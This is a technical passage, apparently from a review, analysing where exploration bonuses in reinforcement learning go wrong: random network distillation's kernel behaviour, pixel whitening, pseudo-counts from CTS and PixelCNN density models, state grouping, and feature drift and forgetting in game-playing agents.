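A second training frame shows why the inside of a circle can score lower than any single nearby frame would suggest. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have a similarity of 0 to each other, x lies between them with a similarity of 0.7 to each, and both kernels agree. With x₁ alone, the score at x is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. With both, each gets a weight of 0.7, and the score is

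1 − 2(0.49 + 0.49) + (0.49 + 0.49) = 0.02

The agent has never seen anything closer to x than 0.7, yet the score is 98% lower than for a frame unlike any in the data. In a game, x₁ and x₂ could be two familiar rooms and x a new room that shares some features with each. If the target's output for the new room is roughly a blend of its outputs for the other two, the predictor gets it nearly right.

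Jeong and colleagues describe the general case by splitting the target's outputs on the training data into patterns, such as a smooth change from one side of the data to the other or a rapid alternation between neighbors. The predictor learns each pattern at its own speed, measured by an eigenvalue of Θ, which they write as λᵢ. The error left in a pattern is proportional to

(λ / (λᵢ + λ))² × the target's variance in that pattern

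With λ = 0.1, an easy pattern with λᵢ = 10 and a target variance of 10 leaves an error of about 0.001. A hard pattern with λᵢ = 0.1 and a target variance of 0.1 leaves 0.025, which is 25 times as much, even though the variance is a hundredth of the size. So the score stays large only where the target varies in patterns that the predictor learns slowly. In standard RND, the two networks usually share an architecture, and a randomly weighted target then varies mostly in patterns that the predictor learns easily. The formula covers only errors on the training data, but they argue that the same structure determines the errors at unvisited points.

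Distributional RND changes the target's side of this interaction by using several targets. On the test shapes, it improved the contrast between covered and uncovered regions but didn't reliably detect holes.

### Repeated visits in the formula

With λ = 0, the predictor fits a frame perfectly after one visit, so the score is the same whether the agent has seen the frame once or a thousand times. A positive λ can roughly approximate incomplete training. If the agent has seen x₁ n times and nothing else, the score of x₁ is (λ / (n + λ))². With λ = 1, that is 0.25 after one visit and 0.01 after nine. A bonus of 1/√N falls from 1 to 0.33 over the same visits.

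Random network distillation can also rank places in the wrong order. Suppose the agent has visited room A thousands of times and has never entered room D, which has p = c = 0.9 with A. D's score approaches 0.19 and stays there. Room B, which resembles neither A nor D, has had one visit and scores 0.25. The policy therefore gets a larger bonus for returning to B than for entering D, although D would rank first by true visit count.

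How fast RND's bonus declines therefore depends on how fast the predictor trains, which is a hyperparameter. Consistent with this, Burda and colleagues had to slow the predictor's training when they added parallel games. Training the predictor less makes the bonus last longer in every room, including those the agent has already seen often enough.

### How far to trust the formula

The formula is exact only under assumptions that no practical RND agent satisfies. The target must be infinitely wide, so that its outputs follow a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The predictor must be so wide that its weights barely move during training, and it must train to convergence on a fixed dataset. Both networks must also have infinitely many outputs. An agent's predictor has a modest width, trains for a few passes on each batch, and then receives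 different frames because the policy has changed.

Jeong and colleagues discuss two of these assumptions. Their proof assumes that the target's outputs are normal, but they call this stronger than necessary because the formula depends only on the outputs' covariance. They also argue that treating Θ as fixed is natural, because a random target contains no meaningful structure for the predictor to discover, so training has little reason to reshape the predictor's internal features. That argument is plausible, but they didn't test it on a game. They list the predictor's training dynamics and high-dimensional images among the topics that need further study.

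The formula was compared with computed scores on 150 points arranged in two interlocking crescents, using random Fourier targets instead of a random network. The correlation across a grid of test points rose from about 0.65 with 4 outputs to 0.97 with 64 and 0.993 with 256. As defined in this comparison, the score also comes from the idealized predictor, so the high correlation mainly confirms that averaging over more outputs brings the score closer to its limit. It is weak evidence about whether a trained network behaves like the idealized one.

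The circle experiment is better evidence because it used standard RND, and the score in the hole was low, as expected from the formula. A designer can use the formula to predict which kinds of frame will score too low, but shouldn't apply the particular numbers to a real agent.

### High-contrast frames

The one-frame example gave every frame a similarity of 1 to itself, which isn't true of real frames. Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so in a network made only of such units, with no bias terms, doubling every pixel of the whitened frame doubles the final output. If the target and predictor are both networks of this kind, the difference between their outputs also doubles, and the squared error quadruples. The kernel formula gives the same result, because k(x, x) and the other two terms all grow fourfold.

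After whitening, a pixel value of 0 means the pixel is at its average. Doubling a whitened frame moves every pixel twice as far from its average, which doubles the frame's contrast against the average frame. On a 1/√N scale, a place gets four times the bonus if it has had one-sixteenth as many visits. A dark room and a brightly lit room that are equally unfamiliar could therefore get very different bonuses just because their contrast against the average frame differs.

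Busy frames have a similar advantage, because more of their pixels differ from the average. RND's frames have 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, and a typical whitened pixel has a squared value of about 1, so a typical frame has a squared length of about 7,056. If a tenth of the pixels are at the limit of 5, the squared length rises to about 24,000, or 3.4 times as much. The score may not rise by the same factor, because the pattern of pixels has also changed, but the larger input allows a larger error.

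These figures are derived, and the effect may be weaker in practice. Bias terms don't scale with the input, so the fourfold rule is only approximate. The target never trains, so its biases stay at zero if they start there, as they commonly do by default, but the predictor's biases change during training. The limit of 5 also prevents an already extreme pixel from doubling.

Training speed also matters if the same frame recurs. Under plain gradient descent on that frame alone, with Θ fixed, the error on a doubled frame shrinks four times as fast because Θ(x, x) is four times as large. The doubled frame starts with four times the score, but the two scores are equal by the time an ordinary frame has lost 37% of its score, and after that the doubled frame scores lower. The Adam optimizer, which Burda and colleagues used, adjusts each weight's step size and would change these rates. The effect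 is therefore strongest for high-contrast frames that don't repeat, such as the many combinations of animated water and flowers in Pokémon Red, provided the predictor doesn't generalize well among them.

Rescaling the score may not help. In their game experiments, Jeong and colleagues turn every score into log(1 + score) because raw scores vary so much between domains. A score of 4 then gives a reward about 2.3 times as large as a score of 1, instead of four times. But for scores of 0.004 and 0.001, the ratio stays almost four, because log(1 + score) is nearly linear near zero. Trained scores can be that small. In the circle experiment, Jeong and colleagues multiplied them by 10,000 to make them visible.

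### Pixels that seldom change

Whitening divides by each pixel's standard deviation, so a pixel that rarely changes gets a very large value when it does. If a pixel has only two possible values and shows the rarer one in a fraction q of all frames, its whitened value in those frames is √((1 − q)/q).

| Share of frames with the rarer value | Whitened value | After the limit of 5 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
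| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 5 | 25 |

The whitened value of a two-valued pixel doesn't depend on the difference between its two original values. A pixel that changes by one shade of gray gets the same whitened value as one that changes from black to white, as long as the changes are equally rare. A change too faint for a player to notice can therefore alter the network's input as much as a new object on the screen. The rarer value is clipped to the limit of 5 if it appears in fewer than one frame in 26.

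Whitening often helps exploration because it amplifies changes in pixels that were constant before, and a new room usually changes many of them. Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over an episode of Montezuma's Revenge and found spikes when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. Many of those events also change pixels that are otherwise static, but the paper didn't isolate whitening's contribution to the spikes. Whitening becomes a problem when the rare change is irrelevant. Suppose a counter in the corner of the screen changes once every few hundred steps and keeps reaching new values. The counter's pixels have a very small standard deviation, so each change gives the network a strong signal unrelated to where the agent is.

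Clipping whitened pixels to [−5, 5] can also make an unvisited room seem familiar. The starting values of μ and σ come from a random agent, which rarely leaves the first room, so they describe that room. When the trained agent first enters another room, many pixels that had never changed take new values, and whitening and clipping send them to 5 or −5. If the old background was black, a medium gray wall and a white wall both become 5. Two unvisited rooms with the same outline but different shading may then look almost identical to the networks, so a visit to either lowers the score of both. As the agent spends more time in new rooms, σ grows and the differences return.

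Because μ and σ keep changing, the same original frame becomes a different input later in training. The target's output for that frame changes even though its weights are fixed, and the predictor's error on the frame can rise without any forgetting.

### Measurements on cluttered images

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2019) made the closest measurement of these effects in *Curiosity-Bottleneck*. They tested how novelty scores respond to distractions in images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). In each test, they varied how rare one class was by keeping between 10% and 90% of its training images, and they added a distraction to between 10% and 90% of the images. Then they scored new images of that class that also contained distractions. An ideal score would rise as the class became rarer and wouldn't depend on how common the distraction was.

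The distractions were noise over the whole image, a random number of small boxes of noise, or a shrunken picture from another class pasted at a random position. They trained a new model for every combination and summarized the results in a signal-to-distraction ratio, which is higher when the distraction affects the score less. They compared RND with their own method, which learns to keep only the information that helps predict the label or the game's reward.

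| Distraction | RND, digits | Their method, digits | RND, clothing | Their method, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes of noise | 2.29 | 2.57 | 1.44 | 4.97 |
| Pasted object | 2.18 | 2.82 | 1.70 | 3.09 |
| Noise on every pixel | 0.57 | 1.76 | 0.53 | 1.78 |

RND did worst by far when noise covered the whole image. On digits with boxes or pasted objects, it came fairly close to the paper's method, so the clothing results are the stronger evidence of a general weakness. Unlike RND, the paper's method had access to labels, which identify exactly what counts as a distraction. RND still did better than SimHash, a counting method that groups images with a hash function and never scored above 0.22.

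Noise on every pixel increases the squared length of an image, which would fit the scaling argument. But it also makes every image distinct and changes border pixels that are otherwise nearly always black. The experiment can't separate these causes because it varied how rare a distraction was. A test of the scaling argument would compare plain and busy images that the predictor had seen equally often.

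Kim and colleagues also let agents act on such scores. In their Treasure Hunt game, the agent searches a grid for an item it can see only from nearby, and receives a reward for each item it finds. Boxes of noise appeared when the agent stood still for a certain number of steps in one version of the game, and when it came near a corner of the map in the other. Agents using their method collected significantly more reward than the others over 122 million steps with five random seeds. The paper reports that agents using the other methods, including RND, often stopped moving in the first version and stayed near a corner in the second.

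A policy would learn that behavior if it were collecting bonus from the boxes, which differed every time and so always gave the predictor something new to learn. The behavior is direct evidence against the claim that RND is immune to noisy televisions. However, Kim and colleagues reported it for the comparison methods as a group and didn't publish how often the RND agent stayed near the boxes.

They also added noise boxes at random to a tenth of the frames in three Atari games, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge and Solaris. Their method scored higher than RND with the boxes and remained competitive without them, though these runs used only two random seeds. The boxes appeared regardless of what the agent did, so a policy couldn't seek them out. RND's lower scores must therefore come from noise in the bonus or in the policy's observations.

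Anyone with a trained RND model can test the scaling argument without running the game again. The test is to multiply the whitened pixels of stored frames by 0.5 and by 2, then score both versions without applying the limit of 5 again. In a network without bias terms, the two scores would differ by a factor of 16. A ratio near 1 would mean that contrast has little effect on the score in that model.

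## Predicting where density models and pseudo-counts will be wrong

A pseudo-count is an estimated number of visits, whereas an RND score has no natural unit. Bellemare and colleagues derive the pseudo-count from the probability a density model assigns to an observation and how much that probability rises after the model is updated on the observation once more. Errors in the pseudo-count often come from that rise.

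### From two probabilities to a count

Let r be the model's probability for an observation now, and r′ its probability for the same observation after training on it once more. Suppose both came from an ordinary tally, with N visits to this observation out of n visits in total. Then

r = N / n and r′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

The first equation gives n = N / r. Substituting that into the second and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

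N = r(1 − r′) / (r′ − r)

If a state has 10 of 100 visits, exact counting gives r = 0.1 and r′ = 11/101, or about 0.1089. The formula then gives 0.1 × 0.8911 / 0.00891 ≈ 10, the true count.

Suppose a density model also starts at 0.1, but one observation raises its probability twice as far, to 0.1178. The pseudo-count falls to about 4.95, and a bonus of 1/√N grows from 0.32 to 0.45. The state is the same, and the model's probability before the update was exactly right. The bonus is larger only because the model learned faster from one observation than a tally would.

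When the probabilities are small, the pseudo-count N is close to r / (r′ − r), where r and r′ are the probabilities the density model gives a state before and after training on it once more. If the rise from r to r′ is k times too large, the count is about k times too small, and a bonus proportional to 1/√N is about √k times too large. This is false novelty. A rise that is too small has the opposite effect, false familiarity. A designer who checks only the accuracy of the probabilities would miss both errors.

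If the model's probability for an observation doesn't rise after it trains on that observation, from r to a larger r′, the pseudo-count is infinite and the bonus is zero. If the probability falls, the pseudo-count N is negative and 1/√N is not a real number. Bellemare and colleagues therefore require the model to be "learning-positive", meaning that r′ is at least as large as r for every observation after every history. A tally always meets this condition, but a neural network may not.

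### Prediction gain

The probability of a whole game frame can be too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number, so programs work with logarithms. The prediction gain is log r′ − log r, and for small probabilities

N ≈ 1 / (e^gain − 1)

A gain of 0.69 means that the probability doubled, which corresponds to one earlier visit. A gain of 0.01 corresponds to about 100.

A designer could use the gain as the bonus, but Bellemare and colleagues prove that it is never larger than 1/N, so it shrinks too fast to have the guarantees of a 1/√N bonus. In their tests on 60 Atari games, the gain did well early and the variants were level by 50 million frames, but the 1/√N bonus was ahead by 200 million. They attribute this to the other variants exploring too little.

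### Counting with pixels

The density model, based on context tree switching (CTS), first shrinks each frame to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of gray. A separate small model for each of the 1,764 positions then predicts that pixel's shade from up to four neighbors above and to the left. The frame's probability is the product of the probabilities these models give to the actual shades. The small models learn quickly because they work by counting.

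The Freeway test described earlier used this model, with an agent that waited for 250,000 frames, moved the chicken up for 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first arrival and then grew roughly in line with the number of arrivals. It also rose slightly during the second wait, when the chicken stayed at the bottom, because frames with the chicken at the bottom and at the top have a lot in common. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. Both pseudo-counts were a fraction of these numbers, and their ratio also differed from the ratio of the true counts.

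A simpler model shows where such errors come from. Suppose each pixel has its own tally and ignores its neighbors. Let m be the fraction of past frames in which a pixel had the shade it has now. Applying the limit that Bellemare and colleagues derive for models of this type gives

N ≈ n(1 − r) / S

where n is the number of frames so far and S is the sum of (1/m − 1) over all the pixels. A pixel that never changes adds nothing to S. A pixel that is light half the time adds 1, and a shade that appeared in 1% of frames adds 99.

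If 100 pixels flicker at random between two shades while the rest of the screen stays still, S is 100. After the agent spends 10,000 frames in one place, the pseudo-count is about 100 and the bonus is 0.1, ten times the 0.01 that a true count for the place would give. An exact tally of whole frames would do much worse, since the pixels can form 2¹⁰⁰ different frames.

The same model can also give a new frame a high pseudo-count. Suppose a room has a lamp on the left and a lever on the right, each one pixel in size. In 5,000 frames the lamp is on and the lever is down, and in another 5,000 the lamp is off and the lever is up. The agent then sees the lamp on and the lever up for the first time. Each pixel has had its current shade in half of the earlier frames, so r is 0.25, S is 2 and the pseudo-count is 3,750. The bonus is 0.016, whereas a true count would give a bonus of 1 on this first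 visit.

CTS would make the same mistake here, because it predicts each pixel only from adjacent pixels and can't capture how two distant objects are related. This limitation helps in Freeway, where each car is in a familiar position even when the whole arrangement is new.

Arjovsky calls these errors under-generalization, where the model behaves like an exact count, and overgeneralization, where it assigns little novelty to states that differ in ways that matter for reward. Which one occurs depends on the model's capacity and on the patterns it learns most easily, and he notes that designers often find those patterns hard to control. The flickering pixels and the lamp show that one model can make both errors in the same game.

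### Learning speed and PixelCNN

Suppose a density model moves the probability of each observation it sees a fraction α of the way toward 1, and shrinks all the others by the same fraction. An observation with probability r then has a pseudo-count of r(1 − α)/α. If α is 1/n, where n is the number of observations so far, the model is an ordinary tally. Bellemare and colleagues point out that with α = n^(−2/3) the probabilities still converge to the true values, but the pseudo-counts fall increasingly far behind the true counts. After a million observations, an observation seen 100,000 times has a pseudo-count of about 1,000, so a bonus proportional to 1/√count is ten times too large.

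With a constant α, the pseudo-count stops growing. If α is 0.001, a place that receives 10% of all visits keeps a pseudo-count of about 100, and its bonus never drops below 0.1, a floor like the ones described earlier. The bonus also rises again when the policy leaves, because r shrinks. After 1,000 steps elsewhere, it would be about 0.165.

Neural networks often train with a constant learning rate, so this matters for any designer who wants to replace CTS with a more capable model. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, used a small version of PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and applies the same weights across the whole screen. They took three precautions:

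- **Training once on each frame, in order.** Neural networks usually train on shuffled batches, partly to prevent forgetting. The theory calls for a single pass, and extra batches could also disturb the running averages that the optimizer keeps. With some tuning, ordered training was about as stable as shuffled training.
- **Shrinking the gain.** A constant learning rate of 0.001 worked best for the network, but the gain then didn't fall fast enough. They multiplied it by 0.1/√n, where n is the number of frames the model has trained on.
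- **Cutting off negative gains at zero.** An optimizer can overshoot and lower the probability of the frame it has just trained on, so the network isn't reliably learning-positive.

The resulting pseudo-count is

N = 1 / (exp(0.1 × n^(−1/2) × gain) − 1)

with any negative gain set to zero.

These precautions also introduce errors. The factor 0.1/√n shrinks with every frame the agent sees, including frames from other rooms. A frame with a gain of 1 earns a bonus of about 0.03 after 10,000 frames but only 0.01 after a million, so the agent earns less for a room it finds late than for an equally new room it finds early. The factor doesn't change how frames rank at any one moment, but it makes the bonus smaller relative to the game's reward. The cutoff also gives a bonus of zero to any frame on which the optimizer overshoots, even if the frame is new.

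PixelCNN is a more capable density model than CTS, but it didn't always lead to better exploration. The PixelCNN agent reached a higher best score than the CTS agent in 52 of 57 Atari games. Montezuma's Revenge was an exception, where the PixelCNN agent scored 2,514 points and the CTS agent scored 3,706, averaged over three runs.

CTS treats each screen position separately, so an object familiar on the left looks new on the right. Ostrovski and colleagues also tested whether this hurts CTS by building a version that pools statistics across positions. In Q\*bert and Zaxxon, where rewards are frequent, the original CTS bonus slowed learning or made it level off early, while the pooled version did no harm. Pooling didn't help in Gravitar, Private Eye and Venture, where rewards are rare. These results fit the idea that under-generalization produces distracting bonuses, but they show that pooling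 accounts for only part of PixelCNN's advantage.

Because the learning rate was constant, PixelCNN's gain never vanished completely. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent routinely returned to the right-hand side of a room with torches, where it earned no game reward, to "take in the sights". Ostrovski and colleagues regard the lasting bonus as useful because it marks places that the agent learns to return to. A policy exploiting false novelty would also make such visits. But the researchers illustrated the behavior with a single episode and didn't compare it with an agent rewarded using true counts, so the evidence of exploitation is only suggestive.

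In another test, with the gain 10 to 100 times larger, several runs reached record peak scores, but training could become less stable. The agent's total reward was capped at 1, so a very large bonus could push it to the cap almost everywhere, and the reward would then no longer distinguish one place from another.

### Plain images with high probability

Density models can give higher probability to unfamiliar images than to images like those they trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) reported this for several kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles and then gave higher probability to photographs of house numbers. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2020) linked this to simplicity.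 Images that a standard compression program can shrink more tend to get higher probability, whatever the model trained on.

The −log q bonus that Lee and colleagues use depends directly on the probability q, so a plain room that the agent has never entered could earn less than a busy room it knows well. A screen of pure static would also earn a high bonus permanently. If each of 1,764 pixels takes one of eight shades at random, even a perfect model gives −log q of about 3,668 for every frame.

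A pseudo-count depends on the relative change in probability, so the absolute probability mostly cancels out. If a plain frame's probability rises from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and a busy frame's from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, both have a pseudo-count of 1. The bonus for static also falls with experience. In the simple pixel model, static has an S of 12,348, so after a million frames its pseudo-count is about 81 and its bonus is 0.11, which is still more than 100 times the bonus for a place with a million visits.

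The likelihood findings therefore don't show that pseudo-counts fail on plain images. But the confident pixel predictions that make a plain image probable can also make its gain small, because they have almost no room to improve. If the simple pixel model has trained on 100,000 frames and predicts every pixel of a new frame with probability 0.99, then S is about 18 and the pseudo-count is about 5,600, even though the agent has never seen the frame. If the predictions were 0.9, the pseudo-count would be about 510.

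Something similar should happen in a neural network. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the gain is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient of log r. If the network already predicts each pixel confidently and correctly, that gradient is close to zero, so an unvisited plain room could score as familiar.

CTS has some protection because it keeps separate statistics for each position. If the agent has only seen a bright wall in one part of the screen, a dark wall there is unfamiliar to CTS. PixelCNN uses the same weights everywhere, so it can learn in one corner that dark pixels usually have dark neighbors and apply that to a dark wall anywhere. This is an inference from how the models work. The two studies of likelihood compared probabilities from trained models and did not measure how much a frame's probability rises after one more training step.

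### When a density model groups states

Ali Taïga and colleagues analyzed pseudo-counts by treating a density model as a way of grouping states, which they call an abstraction. For example, a model that cannot distinguish the frames in a room treats the room as one state. Grouping lets the agent learn faster because the number of samples it needs depends on the number of groups instead of the number of states. But the best policy for the groups may not be the best policy for the actual environment.

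Their theorem compares a group's pseudo-count with its true count. It assumes that four positive constants a, b, c and d exist such that, for every group and action and after every possible sequence of visits,

- the model's probability for the group is between a and b times the group's true share of visits, and
- the rise in the true share after one more visit is between c and d times the rise in the model's probability.

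Then

a²c × true count ≤ pseudo-count ≤ b²d × true count

The paper prints the ratio in the second assumption inverted, but the bounds require the form used here. A model whose probability rises too fast must have a lower pseudo-count, like the 4.95 in the earlier example.

Suppose a = 0.8, b = 1.25, c = 0.5 and d = 2. A group with 100 visits can then have a pseudo-count from 32 to about 312, and its bonus can be from 0.18 to 0.057, whereas the true count would give 0.1. Constants this close to 1 are a strong requirement, because they must hold at all times and for any policy.

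Overestimated counts are the more serious problem because they make the bonus too small for the guarantee to hold, which Ali Taïga and colleagues call under-exploration. They conclude that a pseudo-count bonus must under-explore unless b and d are both 1, in which case the pseudo-count equals the true count. Under their formula, the guarantee weakens quickly. Suppose the algorithm must succeed with 90% probability, and the number of groups times the number of actions times the required visits to each is one million. If the bonus is 5% too small, the guaranteed probability falls to about 69%, and if it is 11% too small, there is no guarantee.

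The agent may still succeed without the guarantee, since the bonus in the proof is usually larger than necessary. Multiplying the bonus by √(b²d) restores the guarantee. With the constants above, that factor is about 1.8, and the agent may need up to 9.8 times as many samples.

Those bounds are for a whole group's pseudo-count, but an agent normally computes the pseudo-count of the single frame it sees. A frame's pseudo-count turned out to be larger than its group's count, although Ali Taïga and colleagues had expected it to be a fraction of that count. The table shows this for a group of 100 frames that always have equal probability, after 1,000 visits in total.

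| Visits to the group | Pseudo-count of one frame | Bonus from the group's visits | Bonus from the pseudo-count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 111 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 500 | 996 | 0.045 | 0.032 |
| 900 | 8,928 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 990 | 98,118 | 0.032 | 0.003 |

The pseudo-count formula comes from a tally, in which the probability of one frame can rise to 1. Here it can't rise above 0.01, because the model always divides the group's probability among 100 frames. As the group's probability approaches 1, each frame's probability almost stops rising, so the formula gives a very large count.

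A policy that stays in one room can therefore lose its bonus there long before it has learned what is in the room. Ali Taïga and colleagues constructed a one-step task to show the harm. One action always gives a reward of 0.001, and the other gives 100 once in 10,000 tries, or 0.01 on average. An agent has to try the second action many times to find out that it is better, but inflated counts can remove its bonus too early. They acknowledge that the example is pathological.

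The inflation is small if visits are spread widely. If a frame's pseudo-count never exceeds a tenth of the total, it is at most 22% above the group's count. One suggested way to keep visits spread out is to make the agent act at random some of the time. A corrected pseudo-count removes the inflation when the frames in a group are exactly interchangeable, but computing it requires training the density model twice at every step.

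They then tried pseudo-counts in a grid of nine rooms, with a reward in the top right corner and a density model that gave every square in a room the same probability. The bonus encouraged the agent to move between rooms but didn't guide it within a room, so it relied on random actions to find the doors. In some settings the agent failed completely, while an agent with exact counts did relatively well in most of them. The pseudo-count agent collected more reward than the exact-count agent over the first 10,000 steps, because it didn't try every action in every square. The corrected pseudo-count made no noticeable difference, so the problem was the coarse grouping of squares.

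### An accurate density can still mislead

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a density bonus can fail even when the density is exactly right. Their example is a linear bandit, a one-step task in which each action is a list of numbers and its average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights the agent doesn't know.

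Suppose each action is a pair of numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. After trying (1, 0) 100 times, the agent knows the first weight well but has learned nothing about the second. The action (−1, 0) is far from anything the agent has tried, so its density bonus would be high. But its average reward is the negative of the one the agent has already measured. Under the typical assumption that each weight has a prior variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 1, the uncertainty about this reward (its posterior standard deviation) is 0.1. The action (1, 0.5) is four times closer to the tried action, but its uncertainty is 0.51 because its reward also depends on the second weight. A density bonus would therefore rank these two actions in the wrong order.

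The difference in the number of tries grows with the number of weights, d. An agent that tries actions within a distance ε of every possible one needs on the order of 1/εᵈ tries, while an agent that uses the linear structure needs on the order of d. With ten weights and a distance of 0.1, that is roughly 10 billion tries against 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Visit counts are a poor stand-in for uncertainty about reward when experience in one place also reveals the reward in another. Osband and colleagues go further and conclude that counts are generally a poor basis for exploration once states can't be listed in a table. That is broader than their example supports, since few games have rewards as simple as the example's, and they accept that density bonuses have worked well in Montezuma's Revenge.

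They also compared a bonus based on true visit counts with their own method, an ensemble of value networks that each include a fixed random network. The task was a chain of states in which the agent had to choose the right action many times in a row. The agent with true counts learned much more slowly, even with the best bonus size they found. They suggest that one reason is that such bonuses carry uncertainty inefficiently across many steps. An error-free pseudo-count would at best have matched the agent with true counts.

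## Checking for features that change during training

Standard random network distillation (RND) and the CTS density model compute novelty from pixels. Many other novelty estimators compute it from features, a shorter list of numbers that a network called an encoder produces from each frame. The encoder usually trains while the agent explores. When its weights change, the same frame gets different features, and an estimator that had learned the old ones may score the frame as new.

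### Why designers use learned features

Frames contain a lot that has nothing to do with exploration. The Atari game *Pitfall!* has an on-screen timer, so its frames change even when the agent stands still. A common remedy is to train the encoder on inverse dynamics, where a network receives the features of two consecutive frames and predicts which action the agent took between them. The timer doesn't help with that prediction, so training tends to leave it out of the features. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (Saade, Kapturowski et al., 2023) builds on this method.

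A designer could train the encoder first and then freeze it, but that requires frames from the whole environment. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that random play mostly yields frames from near the start. So in practice the encoder often learns from frames the policy collects, which change as the policy does.

### A frame whose features move

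Suppose a frame's features are (1, 2), and a predictor has learned to output (1, 2) for it, so its novelty score, the squared prediction error, is 0. The encoder then trains on other frames, and this frame's features become (1.3, 2.4). The predictor still outputs (1, 2), so the score is now 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. If a room the agent has never entered scores 0.2, the policy gets a larger bonus for the old frame than for the new room.

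A novelty predictor's error can rise even if the encoder doesn't get worse. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines drift as a change in a network's internal representation of a task without a change in its performance on that task. If training rotates every feature vector by ten degrees, the distances between them stay the same, and the layers above the encoder can adjust and predict actions as well as before. But a vector of length 3 moves by 0.52, so a novelty predictor that had matched it exactly now has a squared error of 0.27.

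More visits to a frame only partly correct the error. Suppose each encoder update moves the frame's features another 0.05 in the same direction, and each predictor update closes a tenth of the gap between the prediction and the features. The gap then settles at 0.5 and the score at 0.25, however often the policy visits. If the policy stays away and the predictor learns nothing about the frame from similar ones, the gap reaches 1 after 20 encoder updates.

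### Three causes of a rising score

A familiar frame's score can rise because the encoder trains, because the designer trains the RND target, or because the predictor forgets. Forgetting doesn't move the target. In the example, the target would stay at (1, 2) while training on other frames moved the predictor's output to, say, (0.7, 1.6), and the score would again be 0.25.

Logged scores alone can't separate these cases. If the vectors are logged too, the predictor's new output can be compared with the frame's old features. The error is 0 if the encoder moved, because the predictor still gives the old answer, and 0.25 if the predictor forgot.

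| Cause | Target or feature vector | Typical pattern in the stored frames' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trains | Moves | Many frames rise together after encoder updates; frames the policy still visits recover first |
| RND target trains | Moves | Familiar frames settle above zero instead of approaching it |
| Predictor forgets | Stays the same | Frames the policy has left rise, then fall soon after it returns |
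| Whitening statistics change | Moves under current statistics, not under saved ones | Frames rise when the agent reaches rooms with different pixels |

The last row is there because changing whitening statistics can look like forgetting. The check goes as follows:

1. Early in training, store a few hundred raw frames. Include some from the starting area, some from places the agent has seen and left, and some that the estimator never trains on, taken from another run or a later level. If the bonus comes from predicting the next frame, store the frame, the action and the next frame together.
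2. Save the current whitening statistics.
3. At regular intervals, run the estimator on the stored frames without training it and without updating any running statistics. Log the raw score, the target or feature vector and the predictor's output. Do this once with the saved whitening statistics and once with the current ones.
4. Log how often the policy has visited each stored place since the last check.
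5. Divide the familiar frames' average score by that of the frames the estimator has never trained on. If the familiar frames go from 0.02 to 0.05 while the others fall from 0.5 to 0.4, the ratio rises from 4% to 12.5%.
6. When the ratio rises, compare the new predictor outputs with the old target vectors to find the cause.

The division in step 5 keeps a change in the overall size of the features from looking like a change in novelty. If an encoder doubles all its features and the predictor's outputs double with them, every score quadruples but the ranking of frames stays the same.

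### Forgetting in RND

Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023) made the most direct measurements of forgetting in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*. They trained RND in a 10 by 10 grid where each location had its own random vector of 32 numbers. The agent started in the center, moved at random and could not step back onto the starting square. They tracked the starting square's score over a million steps.

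With episodes of 200 steps, the starting square's novelty score kept falling, because the agent returned there every 200 steps and the predictor trained on it again. The score rose with one endless episode, and also when each episode was ten steps longer than the last, even though the agent still returned to the start at every reset. The longer the predictor trained on other squares between visits, the more it forgot about the starting square. The predictor trained on one observation at a time, so the experiment probably exaggerates how fast a predictor forgets when trained on large mixed batches.

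The same thing happened in Jamesbond, an Atari game in which the agent can move in only one direction. The bonus for the opening frame, which is the same in every episode, rose through training. Hwang and colleagues also stored an episode played by the policy at 20 million frames and used the estimator from three stages of training to score the dangerous moments just before the agent died. The scores were lower at 60 million frames than at 20 million, but higher again at 100 million. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the agent had by then begun to reach the ocean, which has a different background and new enemies. The ocean also changes the pixels' averages, so changes in the whitening statistics could have produced part of the rise.

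One experiment tested the effect of forgetting by making an agent's true visit counts decay. In MultiRoom-N6, a small grid game with six rooms, the agent with intact counts reached an average reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. Multiplying all counts by 0.9995 at every iteration lowered the reward, and multiplying by 0.999 brought it almost to zero. At 0.999, the count for a place falls from 1,000 to below 1 after 7,000 iterations without a visit, so the place looks as new to the agent as one it has never seen.

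The proposed fix, FARCuriosity, uses different predictors for different parts of the game. When the score jumps to more than ten times its recent average, the agent stores the current predictor and starts a new one. When a frame closely resembles the one at which it stored an earlier predictor, it reloads that predictor. In Jamesbond the method averaged 13,073 points, against 2,946 for RND and 3,061 for an agent with no bonus. It beat RND in eight of 16 games, mostly visually varied ones, but in Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0 and RND scored 210.

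A new predictor is untrained, so it gives even familiar frames high novelty scores until it trains. In Tennis, where only the players and the ball move, the method still created about 600 predictors. A policy could in principle collect bonus by triggering the creation of new predictors, but Hwang and colleagues didn't assess how well the method divided the games.

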